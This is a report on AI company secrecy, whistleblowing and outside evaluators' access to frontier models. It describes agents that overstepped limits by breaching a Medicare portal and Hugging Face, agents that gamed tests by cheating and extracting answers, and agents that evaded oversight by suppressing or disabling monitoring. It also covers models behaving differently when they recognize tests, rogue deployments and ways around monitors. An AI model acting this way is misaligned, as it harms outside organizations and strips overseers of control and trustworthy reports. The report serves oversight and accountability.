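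The tents resembled Groves's compartments but were apparently less strict. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes a safety researcher posting a proposal against hard-to-monitor model designs in 2026, in an internal chat channel that about two dozen employees, including the chief scientist, could read. Like the colloquium at Los Alamos, the channel was open only to insiders.

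AI companies also withhold technical details and research from outside scientists. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its GPT-4 model left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One employee told the newspaper that managers had blocked two papers, one that reflected badly on Google's model and one about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a December 2025 index of AI developers' openness, records that OpenAI disclosed neither its five largest sources of new human-generated training data nor the instructions it gave those sources.

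Companies often have a model for some time before the public learns of it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. It spent much of those seven months on safety testing, so the gap was not simply concealment. But a company can also use an unannounced model internally, which may expose people outside the company to a system they have never heard of.

### The Medicare breach

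According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute in Australia on 18 June 2026. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an AI system that can browse the web and run code on its own, to find out about public spending on medicine. It used an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

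OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The 84 days in the title of Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the breach to the email. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find out what its agent had done, then at least 29 more to notify the agency. It attributed the delay in notifying the agency to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

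The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They found it the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office learned of it only nine days after the email arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He complained about the delay and the use of a general mailbox. Documents the government later gave parliament show that its staff had worried OpenAI might go public before they were ready, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the last two weeks of silence.

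On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six examples that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting other organizations on a "Slow Track". Delaying public disclosure makes sense because criminals could use a security hole before its owner closes it. But Services Australia owned the affected system and needed an early warning, even an incomplete one, because anyone else could have found the same hole.

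Other organizations also learned late about misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had found out. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organizations to misbehaviour by its agents.

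Government investigators have complained too. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incidents and that every major AI company faced the same problem. No court has tested the allegations.

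### Why companies keep things confidential

AI companies usually give four reasons for confidentiality: thieves might steal their models, criminals might misuse them, competitors might copy their methods, and customers expect privacy. Each reason is sound for some of the information. Publishing a model's weights would give the model to everyone. A detailed account of how somebody got a model to help with a biological weapon could serve as instructions, much like the list of H5N1 mutations. Records of what an agent did may contain a customer's private messages, although a company can remove names or let reviewers read the records under supervision.

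Model designs are harder to classify. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but excluded "model architectures" because of the risk of leaks. Unlike a bomb's exact dimensions, which are of little use to someone studying fallout, a model's architecture can matter a great deal to someone checking whether the model is safe.

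Since late 2024 OpenAI has sold models that write out intermediate steps while working on a problem. Researchers read these steps, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's own staff used them to investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A model designed to do more of its reasoning internally might be more capable but would leave researchers less to read. Both competitors and people trying to assess the danger would want to know if a company was considering such a design.

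### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In 2025 he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which argues that secrecy about the most advanced systems would be dangerous even if the people keeping the secret meant well.

1. There is a good chance that somebody will train artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of the decade. Kokotajlo defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.
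2. By default, its developer will keep it secret for months. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability 3 to 9 months after it first exists. He expects them to wait longer with AGI, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.
3. During that time only a few dozen people will be checking whether the system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their warnings to take seriously.
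4. Some faults would lead an AI system to hide the fault or resist correction. Once AI systems are more capable than people and have wide access to computers, missing even one such fault could be catastrophic.
5. Even if the system does what its developers want, a handful of people will control something that could help them seize power.

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish their best internal test scores and a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public. He does not want them to publish model weights. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and to let employees criticize the safety case publicly without prior approval. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety cases and to the search for faults.

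The 3-to-9-month figure is a guess, though GPT-4's seven months fall within that range. The claim about brainpower is plausible in terms of the number of people, since 10,000 is nearly 300 times three dozen, but most outsiders would spend far less time on the problem than full-time staff. If each reviewer had a 1 per cent chance of noticing a fault, a group of 36 would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it, and a group of 360 would have a 97 per cent chance. As with nuclear hazards, it would help if some reviewers came from other fields. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, after hearing from a wider range of critics.

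He once thought openness would make matters worse by speeding up the race to build AGI. He now expects competitors to race about as hard as they can regardless, and the Chinese government to use spies and hackers to learn what is happening. He cites the Manhattan Project, which kept the bomb secret from most of Congress but failed to hide it from Stalin.

One reader who commented on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the forum LessWrong doubted that American companies spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Competitors could use test scores and model access to learn which line of research works, raise money, and copy a model by distillation. Another reader answered that investors and people in the industry mostly know already, and that credible disclosure would mainly help everyone else stop dismissing the subject as hype.

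The first reader also worried about misuse, but came to accept that a company could monitor 10,000 researchers well, for example by having people use AI to help check about one conversation in a thousand. There is no easy answer to his other concern, that the most careful companies may also be the most secretive because they spend more on security. Asking every company to disclose could then pass the careful companies' methods to the reckless ones.

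### The case for tighter secrecy

Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the best-known argument for much stricter security in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI companies guarded their work so badly that China could steal both the weights of the most important models and the ideas behind them. He also thought secrecy would help safety, because a country that was a year or two ahead would have time to slow down and fix a dangerous model, while one that was only a month or two ahead might not risk the delay.

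Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with researchers working in secure facilities. He did not think a private company could protect AGI from a foreign intelligence service, or that the company's chief executive should control it. A government project could also give outside experts security clearances, as Congress arranged for the Drell panel.

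Kokotajlo agrees with Aschenbrenner about protecting the weights. They disagree mainly about how much the public should know. Aschenbrenner's strongest point here is the value of a lead, but a lead helps safety only if the people who have it use the time to look for faults and listen to those who find them. A secret government project would also be responsible for both building AGI and judging its hazards, as the Atomic Energy Commission was for bombs and fallout. Kokotajlo expects the White House to keep most outside experts away because each one might leak, and to treat whistleblowers as traitors.

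### Contracts and whistleblower law

Most AI employees sign contracts that forbid them to share confidential information. Until 2024, OpenAI also made departing employees promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise itself, Vox reported that May. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. The company said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and released former staff from the promise.

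SB 53, California's law on frontier AI companies, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. They can also report violations of the law. The largest companies must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

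The law leaves many disclosures unprotected. An agent that reads health statistics without permission probably falls well short of a catastrophe. A new model design that makes reasoning harder to monitor might count, but an employee would have to judge that before speaking. The law also does not protect reports to journalists or private safety organizations. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote on X that he knew of no law covering such disclosures and that there probably shouldn't be one. His view makes sense for trade secrets, since any employee could otherwise send them to a private group and claim to be worried about safety. It is less satisfactory when the company itself has invited the group to investigate.

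Employees can use the protected channels and still change nothing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats about two OpenAI employees. Months before the Hugging Face attack, the two had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier congressional letter did not mention these warnings.

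### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on reading models' chains of thought. That summer Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not monitor.

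On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had drafted a similar proposal and helped METR analyse the attack. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders.

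The three described different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that a manager had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He said he had removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and had permission to discuss it with him. In Wang's account, summarized by Financial Express, OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

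On 8 October the researchers published a letter asking OpenAI's leadership to keep the company's promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

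OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising concerns. It also agreed that companies should preserve the ability to monitor their models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that OpenAI would have said it supported the letter's requests whether or not it meant to follow them.

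OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious, because somebody had apparently leaked a valuable secret and disappearing messages to an outsider make it hard to rule anyone out. Korbak called such messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, which may well be true, but OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work. On the other hand, a company that fires people for breaking clear rules should be able to tell them which rules they broke. The timing fits either account, because the researchers' safety work had put them in contact with the people OpenAI suspected.

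In April 2024, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that he was really fired for warning the board about weak security. OpenAI did tell him which document it objected to.

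Outsiders cannot settle the 2026 dispute because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it or what the further breach of trust was. Press reports differ on what the information was about. Hindustan Times describes a suspected leak about model designs, while Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared and with whom. Three days after that deadline, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, and it did not. But he also said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups, and assessors will depend on those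 colleagues to tell them what to look for.

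## What outside testers of AI models are allowed to see

Most outside testers of AI models work through a remote connection, unlike embedded evaluators. A company invites them to examine a model shortly before release, decides which versions and documents they get, and often reads their report before they publish it.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version and to a "railfree" version that apparently had fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the model for tests, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

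METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Both sides understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, though it thought companies were right to check reports for trade secrets. METR had accepted the same review for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

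METR usually estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR trusted neither number, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

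METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model misbehaving during internal use and reported it, because this suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. But it warned that a later model might seem better behaved only because it had learned to evade monitoring. Testers could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

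METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free access and tokens (the units of text they normally charge for), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has also tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models without the involvement of either Chinese company. Evaluators can do this once a model is public, but they need an invitation to test it before release.

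### How long testers get

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the models, and the group also ran automated tests. The later version scored higher on troubleshooting virology experiments than any model SecureBio had tested before, and higher than every human expert who had taken that test.

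OpenAI had turned off its separate filter for biological content, so SecureBio could see what the model itself would refuse but not how often the finished product would refuse dangerous requests. In some tests the model's response stated a refusal and then gave much of the answer anyway, which a count of refusals alone would have missed. SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards and could not say whether a determined user would get past them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's own safety report on the model, came out two weeks after SecureBio's access ended.

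A blogger, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used Claude to collect other published test periods and spot-checked the results:

| Model | Outside tester | Recorded period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
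| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many companies publish no dates, so the table may not be typical. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. METR used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" that made METR more confident its results were not misleading. METR had to rely on the company's word for this kind of check.

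Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before Anthropic released the model. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, saying the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. A company that gives outside testers a few days can truthfully announce that they tested its model, even if they had no time to investigate the most worrying result.

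Longer tests take up the company's staff and can delay a release. The developers may also keep changing the model, so that outsiders spend a month testing a different version from the one the public gets.

### What each kind of access can test

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes including its chain of thought. They may also get a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal calculations or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can fully examine and alter its internal workings.

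The practical difference depends on what a tester wants to know:

| What the tester gets | What it helps to test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Whether users can easily get harmful answers | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safety training | The most dangerous things the model can do | How well the released product's safeguards work |
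| The model's written reasoning | Whether it failed a task, refused it or underperformed on purpose | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Weights and activations | Hidden abilities, and signs that the model recognizes a test | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Company documents | Whether the company's own tests support its claims | Whether the documents are accurate and complete |

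Activations are the numbers a model calculates while it processes a particular prompt. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Deeper access helps testers assess rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. With grey-box access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only if the tester already knows which answer to look for. White-box access also lets testers search more systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards.

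Documents also help testers. They can use a list of the dangerous subjects in the training data to decide where to look, and full records of the company's own tests can reveal a poor method. But Charnock and colleagues point out that one kind of access does not replace another. Testers with every document could still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because the company itself might not know about it.

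They combined model access, documents and time into three levels. The lowest gives testers black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. The middle level adds grey-box access and more detailed information, and they think companies could offer it now without much security risk. In January 2026 they found no public record of outsiders getting white-box access to a closed model, or more than 20 business days to test one.

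### Models that recognize a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models can often detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would still pass them. Several recent models have written in their chains of thought that they might be in a test.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to measure how its remarks about being tested affected its behaviour. Removing the remarks raised the share of cases in which it acted covertly from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the share from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Testers cannot run this experiment if they can only read the reasoning.

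Reading a model's reasoning may also miss most of the cases in which it recognizes a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognized a test in 6.5 per cent of cases where it did not say so. The model said so in only 0.8 per cent of cases.

Apollo wants outside testers to get a model's raw chain of thought, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train it further. It also wants any company that can suppress a model's awareness of being tested to let outsiders do the same. More generally, Apollo thinks outsiders should get access equivalent to that of the company's own testers unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

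The o3 experiment is good evidence that awareness of a test can change a model's behaviour substantially. The evidence that examining activations solves the problem is weaker, because researchers still have to interpret them and may get it wrong. Anthropic's figures come from its own analysis, and Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it would be one of the testers getting the extra access. But Apollo's demand for equal access is hard to dismiss, because if a company's own staff cannot judge a model without a particular tool, outsiders probably cannot either.

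### The security risks of access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organization, examined what could go wrong if companies opened up their models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project. The resulting matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. Part of it looks like this:

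| Access | Model theft | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internal workings | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internal workings | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

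Even a tester who can only ask questions could collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test make every other risk worse.

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the risks are hypothetical. Few of their real examples involve outside testers. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the whole model appeared on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a reason not to hand out copies of a model, but it is less relevant to testers who examine a model on the company's own servers.

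The report recommends short-lived accounts, secure computing environments, records of what testers do, access approved on a need-to-know basis, and connections limited to a defined task. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they could prevent chance discoveries like Segrè's at Oak Ridge. A tester whose connection works only for a biology test will not notice that the model can disable its monitoring.

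### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting this and other duties under the Act. Signatories agree to give independent outside evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, which is longer than any period in the table above.

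But the Code calls only for "appropriate" access and does not specify the tools. Charnock and colleagues think their lowest level of access is the minimum the Code allows, but acknowledge that others may read it differently. Signatories can also go without outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators but find none.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model without the company's invitation, either itself or through independent experts, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can use this power when it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company has complied, or to investigate a serious risk. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The American board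 that oversees nuclear weapons plants also has a legal right of access, but it cannot impose fines.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires the largest AI companies to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to involve any.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State authorities can also demand records after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company in San Francisco the following month. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

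According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of autonomous agents in tests. The figure counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks. The complaint also alleges that agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

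If the complaint is accurate, state investigators got a count of failures that no outside tester would have had the power to demand, but they had to rely on OpenAI to do the counting. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation, and Bonta says the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. The lawsuit also lets him ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce records. That could take years, and the investigation began only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

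### A proposal for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders routinely check AI companies, much as accountants check a company's finances. Auditors would read internal records and interview staff to examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models, protects its systems and makes decisions about safety. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version.

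The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI companies. They say the leading companies should soon move to the second level, where auditors have more access to non-public information and rely less on company statements. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the top two levels.

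One objection to outside audits is their cost, which Brundage and colleagues accept would rise with the level of assurance. If the company pays, its auditors may worry about losing a customer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties and companies to stop shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also call for other ways to fund the work. METR avoids this financial conflict of interest by taking no payment, but it still depends on companies for access.

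Auditors might also leak secrets, or accidentally carry ideas from one company to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize anything too sensitive even for them. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, which would be a problem if the audited company had built the system.

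Finding enough qualified people may be the hardest part, because many who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage worked at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing and collaborated with Apollo on its argument for deeper access. The proposal includes a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. This would make auditors more independent, but it would keep out some of the best-informed candidates while their knowledge was still current.

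## Investigators and evaluators inside AI companies

Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to examine a whole company instead of one model. METR tried this on a small scale in early 2026, using confidential information from four companies. By the end of the year, staff from METR and a few other groups were working in AI companies' offices or preparing to. They could see much more than earlier testers, but how much each group could tell the public depended on what it had negotiated.

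### Four companies and one public report

METR carried out its first joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which was not tied to the release of any model. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that the companies used for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

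Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast each company was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts it could disclose, and wrote one public report about all four.

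METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected making one that robust to become substantially easier for them within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But in June, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's staff for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

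METR disclosed what it had conceded. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without its participation being announced, so readers cannot rule out that another company joined and then withdrew. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR itself decided what was important, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

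METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as any careful author might. The report would have given little help to a reader trying to find out which company supervised its agents worst.

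### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems. OpenAI did not learn until four days later that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to the technical report it published in August.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR's August report on the investigation described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

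Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds to read each message or file. The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the reading, though they said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often missed key details, and some were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said researchers lacked good ways to understand what large groups of agents were trying to do.

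Mother Jones concluded that this was hardly a complete study. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the admissions about the method came from the investigators themselves.

The investigators thought the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Without the investigators, readers would have had only OpenAI's own account, which the company published in a technical report the same day. But the investigators' finding about motive deserves less confidence than their counts of the agents involved, because motives are harder to establish, particularly when AI tools have done much of the reading.

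OpenAI chose to let the investigators in and decided how long they could stay, but they could still take what they learned to people with more power over the company. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the attack and on similar risks across the industry.

### Researchers testing the monitoring systems

METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the conditions. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the computers OpenAI lent them stayed in the building.

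Earlier in the year, a METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic for three weeks, at the suggestion of an Anthropic employee. At both companies, the researchers found previously unknown ways for agents to evade the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every problem that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

The researchers in the OpenAI exercise had deep access but little freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. By contrast, METR had promised readers of the *Frontier Risk Report* that it would mention any important redactions.

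A good argument for keeping the technical details private was that a working method for evading monitoring could help someone misuse the agents. But telling readers that OpenAI had removed a passage would not have revealed the method. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### September's promises and October's negotiations

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access", and days later the company said they should have "editorial independence".

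The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was to pay for the work, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said pooled or government funding would be better.

The negotiations went less smoothly than the public statements suggested. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, another Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

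By 8 October, according to one of these people, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that the account of its demands did not match all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports and said it normally redacted only confidential information.

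The two sides may have meant different things by the same words. A company can say that evaluators control their conclusions and still require them to remove confidential evidence. If readers need that evidence to see why a model is dangerous, the evaluators can publish their conclusion but cannot justify it.

METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked AI companies to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

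### METR at Anthropic

The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working with access similar to its own staff's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did.

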